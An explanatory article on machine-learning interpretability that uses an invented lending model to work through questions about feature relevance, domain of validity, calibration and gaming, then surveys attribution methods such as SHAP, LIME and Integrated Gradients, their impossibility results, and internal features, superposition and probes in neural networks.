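# What questions should be asked to understand a trained model's features, validity and manipulability?

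## The five questions and the terms they use

Interpretability is the area of machine learning research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs and what people can learn by examining them. A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs. Its parameters are the numbers that a training procedure adjusted to fit data, and they no longer change. Trained models range from a single line of arithmetic to large language models with billions of parameters.

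Developers check both kinds in much the same way. They hold some examples back from training, run the finished model on them and count the right answers. The examples held back are the test set. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and y is the true answer, then

test accuracy = (number of test examples with f(x) = y) ÷ (number of test examples).

A model that is right on 900 of 1,000 test examples has a test accuracy of 90%. Developers usually get the training and test sets by splitting one pool of examples at random, as Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Both sets then come from the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training examples. Test accuracy therefore estimates the chance that the model is right about a new example from that distribution, and the estimate is good if the test set is large. Test accuracy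 doesn't measure what the model relies on, where else it works or who can exploit it.

### A small lending model

An invented model makes the gap easy to see. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.2 × phone top-ups,

and approves anyone who scores 50 or more. Phone top-ups are the applicant's purchases of prepaid phone credit. All three quantities run from 0 to 100.

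| | Income | Savings | Phone top-ups | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 + 18 + 10 = 48 | refusal |
| Average applicant | 50 | 40 | 50 | 25 + 12 + 10 = 47 | refusal |

Income, savings and top-ups are the model's input features, the measured properties that the lender gives it. An image classifier's input features are pixel values. A neural network also has internal features, which are properties it computes from the input, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. It represents them in its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. The lending model has essentially no internal features, because it only computes three products and adds them.

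Suppose that top-ups equalled income for everyone in the lender's past data. A second model, with the formula 0.7 × income + 0.3 × savings, would then give every past applicant the same score as the first, and the two would have the same accuracy on any test set drawn from that data. But only the first model uses phone top-ups. For a new applicant with an income of 40, savings of 60 and top-ups of 100, the first model's score is 58 and the second's is 46, so the lender's decision depends on which model it uses. Applicant A could also add ten points of phone credit, which would raise A's score under the first model from 48 to 50, enough for approval, but leave the score under the second at 46.

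Real data are rarely so neat, but partial versions of the problem are common. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what test sets measure and the consequences of mistakes in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. This was correct in the data because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Asthma would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the intended use.

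Another case is image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images but fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice. The American credit score is the case closest to the lending model. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not improve their ability to repay. Lipton argues that such gaming may destroy the score's predictive power, but does not measure the effect.

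### Where the questions come from

Lipton mostly tries to clarify the word "interpretable", which researchers were applying to models for reasons that had little to do with one another. Lipton sorted these reasons into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. A person might be able to follow the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time, give a meaning to each input and parameter, or prove things about the training algorithm, such as that it always reaches the same solution. Post-hoc ("after this") explanation means extracting useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing its mechanism. Examples are a sentence that justifies a decision, a map of the pixels that influenced it, or a similar case from the training data.

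The distinction does not match the usual ranking of models by simplicity. Lipton denies that a model is interpretable just because it is linear, since a linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to follow by hand than a compact neural network. Post-hoc explanations are available for almost any model, but a developer who tunes them to please an audience may end up with ones that are plausible and misleading.

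In 2020 Owen Shen, a computer science student at UC San Diego, turned Lipton's categories into a list of questions to ask about a particular model. *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, a topic index on the forum LessWrong, lists the fuller version under the pseudonym lifelonglearner and dates it to 4 August 2020. An edited version, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, appeared under Shen's real name in the magazine The Gradient. A rougher draft from July had ended with fourteen further questions, some Shen's own and some taken from Lipton's discussion of why people want interpretability. Five of the fourteen matter most to someone about to use a finished model.

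1. "What are the relevant features for the model? What is superfluous?" A useful reply lists the features that affect the output and gives some measure of how much each one does. Often the measure is an attribution, a number for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction.
2. "What is the space of inputs for which the model is well-defined?" Here one needs a boundary. The lending formula returns a number for any three inputs, including those of a child or a company, so "well-defined" has to mean more than "gives an output". The set of inputs on which predictions are reliable enough for a stated use is the model's domain of validity.
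3. "What guarantees does the model have to shifts in distribution?" A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, such as a recession that begins after training. At best the reply is a proven limit on the damage, and more often it is a measured loss of accuracy under one particular shift.
4. "Does the model express uncertainty where it should?" This calls for a comparison of two numbers. Among loans to which a model assigns a 90% chance of repayment, about 90% of borrowers should repay. Agreement of this kind is calibration. The lending model's score of 48 is not a probability, so the lender would first have to attach one to it.
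5. "How easy can the model be gamed after deployment?" To settle this one has to know who can change which inputs, what it costs them and what they gain. Gaming means changing one's inputs to get a better decision without changing what the model is meant to measure. An adversarial input is a related threat: someone alters it on purpose so that the model gets it wrong.

Shen's August version dropped the questions about valid inputs and gaming and gave only short answers to the other three. Shen described these answers as personal thoughts without much research behind them. The list is useful for the form of its questions. A given model can do badly on any of the five, whereas there is no agreed test for "Is this model interpretable?"

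*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) makes the same recommendation with a stronger justification. It treats every summary of a model as a statistic, just as an average is a statistic of a dataset. Formally, a statistic is a mapping F(f, D, x) that takes a model f, a data distribution D and possibly a single input x, and returns one number or a short list of numbers. Test error, measures of robustness and fairness, and attributions all fit this definition. Useful statistics differ from useless ones in having an interpretation, which the paper defines as a clear relation to a question people had before they began the mathematics. Test error has an interpretation because a low value means that the model will probably label a new observation correctly.

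By this standard, the question about features is the weakest of the five. Many attribution methods are supposed to show which features were "important", but they often give very different results for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues argue that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. That seems right as an argument against treating "importance" as a single quantity, but a particular method could still answer a narrower question well, provided its user knows which question that is.

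Bordt and colleagues also warn against using explanations as a substitute for direct measurement. Their example is a class of models simple enough to inspect feature by feature. Inspecting such a model can show whether it rates pneumonia patients as high-risk, but finding out whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use takes a separate fairness measurement. Similarly, the lending model is about as transparent as a model can be, but its three weights don't show how many borrowers with a score of 52 will repay.

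### Others who ask the same things

Designers of AI products have heard similar questions from their users. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, using a "question bank" with nine categories. Three cover the model's input data, output and performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made a given prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fell into the nine categories.

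In these interviews, the practitioners repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, partly because lay users struggle with the numbers and partly because accuracy on test data can differ from the accuracy that users experience. They reported that users wanted to know about limits: how large the training sample was, whom it left out, whether the model would transfer to a new setting, and whether it performed well enough for a particular job. This evidence is second-hand, since Liao and colleagues asked designers at one company what users ask, rather than asking the users themselves. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matches types of question to techniques that can answer them.

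None of the nine categories is explicitly about gaming, but a refused applicant who asks what would have to change to get a different result is asking for the same information a gamer needs. A truthful reply to applicant A is "ten more points of phone top-ups", which would help an honest borrower and a manipulative one equally.

Developers record some of this in model cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed these as short, standard documents to accompany trained models, with entries for intended uses, out-of-scope uses, the groups and conditions that might affect performance, the metrics and decision thresholds, and the evaluation and training data. The entry on out-of-scope uses is a rough description, in words, of a domain of validity. The format is still in use. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to draft the cards, and its template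 adds an entry for potential misuse. But a card records what its writer knows or believes, so an entry such as "not intended for business loans" can come from a careful test or from a guess.

The European Union's AI Act has made parts of the same list legal duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. The text on the *Article 15* page requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, protection against inputs designed to make the model err.

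Neither article mentions calibration. Article 15 also doesn't fit ordinary gaming very well, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. An applicant who buys extra phone credit before applying hasn't broken into anything or reported false information.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Credit scoring of individuals falls under essential services, so the duties would apply to a real lender in the EU from the earlier date.

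### Three kinds of evidence

Investigators can watch a model's outputs, intervene on its inputs, or look inside it.

Watching outputs means running the model on examples as they come and recording what happens. The lender could take 1,000 past loans, compare the decisions with the repayments, and break the errors down by age or region. Test accuracy and calibration checks are evidence of this kind. Watching outputs takes little effort and needs no access to the model's workings, but it covers only the cases in the sample. It also cannot separate features that always move together, which is why it could not tell apart the two lending models with equal accuracy.

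An intervention on the inputs does separate the two models. The investigator changes one input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. Raising A's top-ups from 50 to 60 moves the first model's score by two points and leaves the second's unchanged, so one trial on one applicant distinguishes the models, which a test set of any size could not do. However, the changed inputs can describe applicants who do not exist. An applicant with an income of 0 and top-ups of 100 is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the training distribution produces, and the model's response to it may have no bearing on real customers.

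Looking inside the lending model is trivial because its weights can be read directly, but they are easy to misinterpret. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. In a neural network, the investigator has to work from activations and must first find out what they represent. One common test is ablation, which removes or neutralises part of the network or its input to see what changes.

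A language model's explanation of its own reasons is an output, not evidence from inside the model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to explain them by imitating human players' explanations. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does, whether or not it sounds plausible. Nothing in the second model's training made its explanations faithful to the first model.

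All three kinds of evidence together are still not enough to assess gaming. They can establish that ten points of phone top-ups add two points to the score, but not how much those ten points cost or how many applicants would pay for them. That requires information about the applicants and the price of phone credit.

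## Which inputs drive a prediction

An attribution method withholds a feature's value from a model and records how the output changes. The methods differ in what they substitute for that value and in what they measure. These differences change the attributions even in the lending model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Leo Breiman used it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. An investigator takes cases with known outcomes and records the model's average error, then shuffles one feature's column so that each case receives another case's value, and records the error again. The shuffle keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its link to the outcome. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many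 are Useful*, express the comparison as a ratio called model reliance:

model reliance = expected error with the feature shuffled ÷ expected error with the data intact.

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means the error doubles. The value can fall below 1 if the model has the direction of a relationship wrong, because random values then cause less error than the real ones.

Suppose the lender's score predicts a later repayment rating on the same scale, with a mean squared error of 100. Suppose also that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the inputs, and that each input has a variance of 400. In a linear model, shuffling a feature with weight w then adds 2 × w² × 400 to the error. Income has a weight of 0.5, so shuffling it raises the error by 200 to 300, and its model reliance is 300 ÷ 100 = 3. Model reliance is 1.72 for savings and 1.32 for top-ups.

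These numbers describe the model across all applicants. They don't tell applicant A why A's own score was 48.

### Dividing up one prediction

Shapley values do that. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average one. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in total and |S| of them in S, the Shapley value of feature i is

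φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, one reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each moves the expected output when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders.

This calculation for applicant A assumes that the three features are independent. Before anything is known about A, the expected score is 47. A's income is 40 instead of the average 50, which lowers the score by 0.5 × 10 = 5. Savings of 60 instead of the average 40 raise it by 0.3 × 20 = 6. A's top-ups are average and change nothing. The order in which the features are considered makes no difference, because the model only adds their contributions. So the Shapley values are −5, +6 and 0. They sum to 1, the difference between A's score of 48 and the expected score of 47.

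The zero for top-ups means that A's top-ups were average, not that the model ignores them. Ten more points of top-ups would get A approved. Similarly, the −5 for income does not mean that a higher income would hurt.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method SHAP on these values and justified it with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the average output add up to the model's actual output.
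- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

Among methods that write a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three properties. But this result holds for a given v, so it does not determine how to compute an expected output when some features are unknown.

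The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. The lending model has 2³ = 8 sets of features, but a model with 20 features has more than a million, so SHAP has to estimate the Shapley values.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

The most popular way to estimate SHAP values borrows from another method, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain any classifier without access to its workings. LIME breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It makes several thousand altered copies with random parts switched off and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model with a small number of parts to the results, choosing the model g that minimises

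Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where z is an altered copy and f is the classifier. The weight falls off exponentially with the squared distance between z and the original. The fitted coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out examples, but LIME showed that it used the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and testing on the held-out examples couldn't reveal it because they contained the same headers.

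LIME can only describe a model in terms of the parts of the input it switches on and off. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", a list of image patches won't show why. Its linear fit can also be poor when the classifier's output is highly nonlinear near the input, although the user can check this from the fit's error.

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one replaces its hand-picked weights. With d features, a copy that keeps s of them should get the weight

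(d − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (d − s) ].

For the lending model, this weight is 1/3 for every set of one or two features. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the average score and A's actual score exactly. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

### Adding up gradients

For neural networks, a faster method uses gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. But the gradient at a single point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input.

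Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input x′, the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the slopes on the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest. The average slope, 1/2, multiplied by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points gets within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

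The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline for applicant A is the average applicant, Integrated Gradients gives −5, +6 and 0 again. If it is an applicant with zeros everywhere, the attributions are 20, 18 and 10, so top-ups get about a fifth of the score instead of none. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they compare A with different applicants. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output and no signal, such as a black image. But with that baseline, any black pixel in the input gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

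Sundararajan and colleagues support Integrated Gradients with axioms, including that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions and that interchangeable features with equal values should get equal credit. They prove that among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight line treats interchangeable features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such uniqueness results fix the kind of method and the path in advance. Shapley values average over many paths and can disagree with Integrated Gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

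Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are too restrictive. They show that on smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and zero credit for unused features must give scores close to the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline. The more curved the model, the further the scores can be from this product. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either has identified the features that matter, because the shared axioms already make their scores similar.

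The method has still revealed real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues found that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions in a network that predicted the activity of molecules, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. They also found that a network that sorted questions by type treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### How to fill in a missing feature

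The Shapley calculation for applicant A assumed independent features. Real features are correlated, so the expected output when only some features are known depends on how the unknown ones are filled in. The conditional version draws their values from people who share the known features, while the marginal version draws them from the whole population. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one because conditional distributions are hard to estimate.

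Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much this matters with a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the inputs. The marginal version assigns all of it to the first input. The conditional version assigns 1/4 to each, because knowing the second input reveals the first.

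The same thing happens to the lender if top-ups always equalled income in the past data. In this example, savings are independent of the other two inputs. An applicant with an income of 40, top-ups of 40 and savings of 60 scores 46 under both the original formula and the one without top-ups (0.7 × income + 0.3 × savings), against an average of 47.

| | Income | Savings | Top-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
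| Original formula, marginal | −5 | +6 | −2 |
| Formula without top-ups, marginal | −7 | +6 | 0 |
| Either formula, conditional | −3.5 | +6 | −3.5 |

The conditional version attributes half of the shortfall to top-ups even in the formula that doesn't use them. It also gives the same result for both formulas, because their predictions are the same for every real applicant.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right one and that SHAP's approximation was better than its definition. They argue on causal grounds that a program's inputs cause its output, and that setting one input by hand leaves the others with their usual distribution. They wrote partly to stop people from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

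This seems right if the question is which inputs the model uses. Conditional values measure roughly how much each input reveals about the score, which might be what someone wants if they suspect that a score tracks race through other variables. A drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the model on invented applicants, who account for the entire difference between the first two rows of the table.

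### What is superfluous

A feature can be superfluous because the model doesn't use it or because the task can be done without it. Only the formula that leaves out top-ups doesn't use them. If top-ups always equal income, the task can be done without them with either formula.

Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is low, assuming the model ignores it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a model can depend on a feature even when this average is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions and the model's output varies with the first feature. The marginal SHAP calculation also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and they chose its outputs there so that the feature's SHAP value is zero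 everywhere on the ring. They constructed this model deliberately, so the example doesn't show how often the practice fails. Others have used the same reliance on points outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

The proposed remedy takes little work. It is to shuffle each column of the data independently, so that the rows include combinations that never occurred together, and compute the SHAP values on those rows. A feature whose SHAP value is zero at all such combinations has no effect on the output at any of them. If the average is small, removing the feature is guaranteed to have only a small effect. A version of this guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP.

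To find out whether the task needs a feature, one has to remove it and retrain. If the lender drops top-ups, training can produce the formula with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 without losing accuracy. But the lender could also drop income and keep top-ups. Each feature is superfluous only if the other is kept, so the lender can't assume that all individually superfluous features can be deleted together. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method, Shapley regression values, that handles this by retraining on every subset of features, which would mean eight models here. Because retraining tests the data and the training procedure, it can't show whether the model already in use reads top-ups.

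Fisher and colleagues study many good models together. They choose a class of models and collect every model in it whose expected error exceeds that of a reference model by at most a small amount ε. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance within the set.

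For the lender, take linear models with no negative weights and set ε to zero. With the duplicated data and the error assumptions used for permutation importance, the Rashomon set consists of the formulas

(0.7 − t) × income + 0.3 × savings + t × top-ups,

with t anywhere from 0 to 0.7. All have a mean squared error of 100. Reliance on top-ups is 1 + 8t², so it ranges from 1 to 4.92, and the range for income is the same. A lower end well above 1 would have shown that every good model in the class needs the feature.

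Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect it, so they modelled its scores from public records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that the class of models they considered contained an accurate model that relied on those variables as much as COMPAS does. They left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

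*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that common importance measures are unstable across such sets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the lending family, for example, income matters more than top-ups at t = 0.2 but less at t = 0.5, so no single order fits both models. The proposed solution is to average attributions over many trained models, which means giving up on ordering features within a correlated group. This helps a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but an applicant faces one particular model, for which the order is clear.

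### When attributions are no better than guessing

People mostly use attributions to predict what a model will do if an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't support this. They assume two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline cases.
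- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, and ordinary neural networks qualify. Some of the baseline cases must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

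Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, and two models both give a score of 48 at an income of 40 and average 47 over all applicants. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the score minus the average, so income gets +1 in both models. But near 40, one model's score can rise with income while the other's falls, because a flexible model can always change its scores at other incomes to keep the average at 47. An applicant who sees "+1" therefore can't tell whether reporting more income or less would raise the score.

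The proof does this for any two local behaviours and any attribution value. Call the user's worst-case chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour the specificity, and the worst-case chance of detecting the second the sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip already achieves 50% on both.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They shifted single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the true effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all of the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The gradient has an advantage for very small changes because it measures their effect and doesn't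 depend on distant baseline cases.

The direct alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. To test whether a feature matters at all within a distance δ, one can try n random values in that range and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

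1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect of a single feature about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. Queries work better than attributions because they evaluate the model at the points in question, while an attribution mixes those points with distant ones. For applicant A, one query with top-ups at 60 returns an approval, which the attribution of zero did not indicate.

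One reply is that whether attributions reveal a model's behaviour depends on the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues treat linear models as an exception, where attributions do reveal it. This slightly overstates what SHAP reveals. A can recover the weight of income as −5 ÷ (40 − 50) = 0.5, but only if A knows the average income. The same calculation for top-ups gives 0 ÷ 0, so A can't recover that weight from it.

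Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study explanations of predictions from tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone left open. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any finite number of cases and predict anything for them without changing the SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative once the depth has a known limit, and gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Without these limits, collecting explanations for more applicants doesn't make either method informative.

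Every real tree has a finite depth, but the limit helps only if the person who receives the explanation knows it, and a refused applicant normally doesn't. The standard is also strict in that it covers only what the explanation excludes with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what one could conclude with high probability.

Another reply is that the tests judge attributions on a question they weren't designed to answer. Bordt and colleagues complained that these methods lack a clear question, but SHAP does answer a narrow one, namely how this applicant's values moved the score away from the average. The answer of −5, +6 and 0 is exactly right. However, people use the numbers to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival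 benefit. For a question like that, attributions are best treated as suggestions about which features to query first.

### Saliency maps and randomised networks

Doubts about attribution go back further for images, where the usual output is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential pixels. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained a network on randomised labels, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. According to Taimeskhanov and Garreau's summary, some of the methods were independent of both the model and the data. They also mention that the gradient-times-input method tends to behave like an edge detector, which would help to explain why useless maps looked convincing, since an outline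 of a bird resembles a good explanation of "bird" whether or not the network has learned anything.

Random networks are also a useful control for claims about internal features. For attributions, comparing a trained model with a random network is only a minimum test. It catches methods whose results don't depend on the model, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give results that depend on the model and still fail to predict its behaviour.

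### Attribution for language models

A language model's input features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several attribution methods on six models. Occlusion masks one token at a time and measures the change in the probability of a given response. ReAgent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives instead of masking them. Other methods use gradients.

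Masking a word raises the missing-feature problem again, because the resulting sentence may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, and those interventions must be valid. Masking is valid only if the model saw masked text during training. Gradients fail the first condition, since the effect of a tiny change is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word. Masking fails the second for most models, and only a developer can fix that, by training the model on masked text.

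Attribution methods give conflicting results on text, as they do on tabular data. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP to models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. The two methods' attributions for the same word often differed in size and sometimes in sign.

Researchers compare attribution methods by deleting tokens and measuring how the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests. The disruption test blanks out the tokens with the highest attributions, and the probability of the correct next token should fall sharply. The recovery test blanks out all the other tokens, and the probability should stay high. In a softer variant, a token's attribution sets the chance that it is kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method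 can then score well just by assigning high attributions, because more of the text is kept. It corrects for this by rescaling the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected amount of input.

A single number per token also misses combinations. In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other, so separate scores for "not" and "bad" can't capture the meaning. *SPEX* (2025) searches for a small number of influential combinations among the parts of a prompt. It reproduces models' outputs about 20% more accurately than other methods, but needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer runs. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and reads the combinations off the trees. The features it selects influence the output over 20% more than those chosen one at a time. Because it learns from masked prompts, it too depends on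 the model behaving normally when words are missing.

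## Which internal features a neural network uses

Attribution to pixels or tokens often misses what a network relies on. No single pixel represents a wheel, and moving a photograph of a car ten pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value even though the wheels are still there. Words are better units than pixels, but "bank" can mean a lender or a riverside. To handle such inputs well, a network has to compute properties that no single input feature contains. These internal features are not known in advance, so investigators have to extract them from the activations.

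### Features as directions

For one input, the activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. A unit called a neuron computes each number. Early work found that some neurons respond to more than one feature, so researchers can't simply match each neuron to a single feature. They call such neurons polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

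Most later work has looked for directions instead. One can treat the list of numbers as a point in space, a vector a. A network represents a feature as a direction if it adds a fixed vector d to its activations, multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature, and so on. To read off the first feature, one takes the dot product d₁ · a, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If all the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, every reading is exact. But a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs far more features than that.

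The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit the extra features in by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so each feature interferes with the other two by that amount.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
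|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present alone, the false readings are negative, and the network can remove them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When two features are present, their readings drop by half, and when all three are present they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of the three appears in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only 0.7% of inputs. Features interfere less in spaces with more dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.1 in size, so thousands of features can share the space if few of them appear at once.

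### Probes and the dead salmon

An investigator who already has a feature in mind can look for its direction with a linear probe. To find out whether a network represents the sentiment of film reviews, one runs it on reviews with known labels, records the activations and fits

probability of "positive" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

adjusting the direction w and the number b while the network stays fixed. High accuracy on held-out reviews means that the label can be read from the activations with a single weighted sum.

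A probe can predict a sentence's sentiment from a network's activations even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar test on the language model BERT, with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe still predicted their sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. This is probably because a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on labels can learn that "wonderful" tends to occur in positive reviews.

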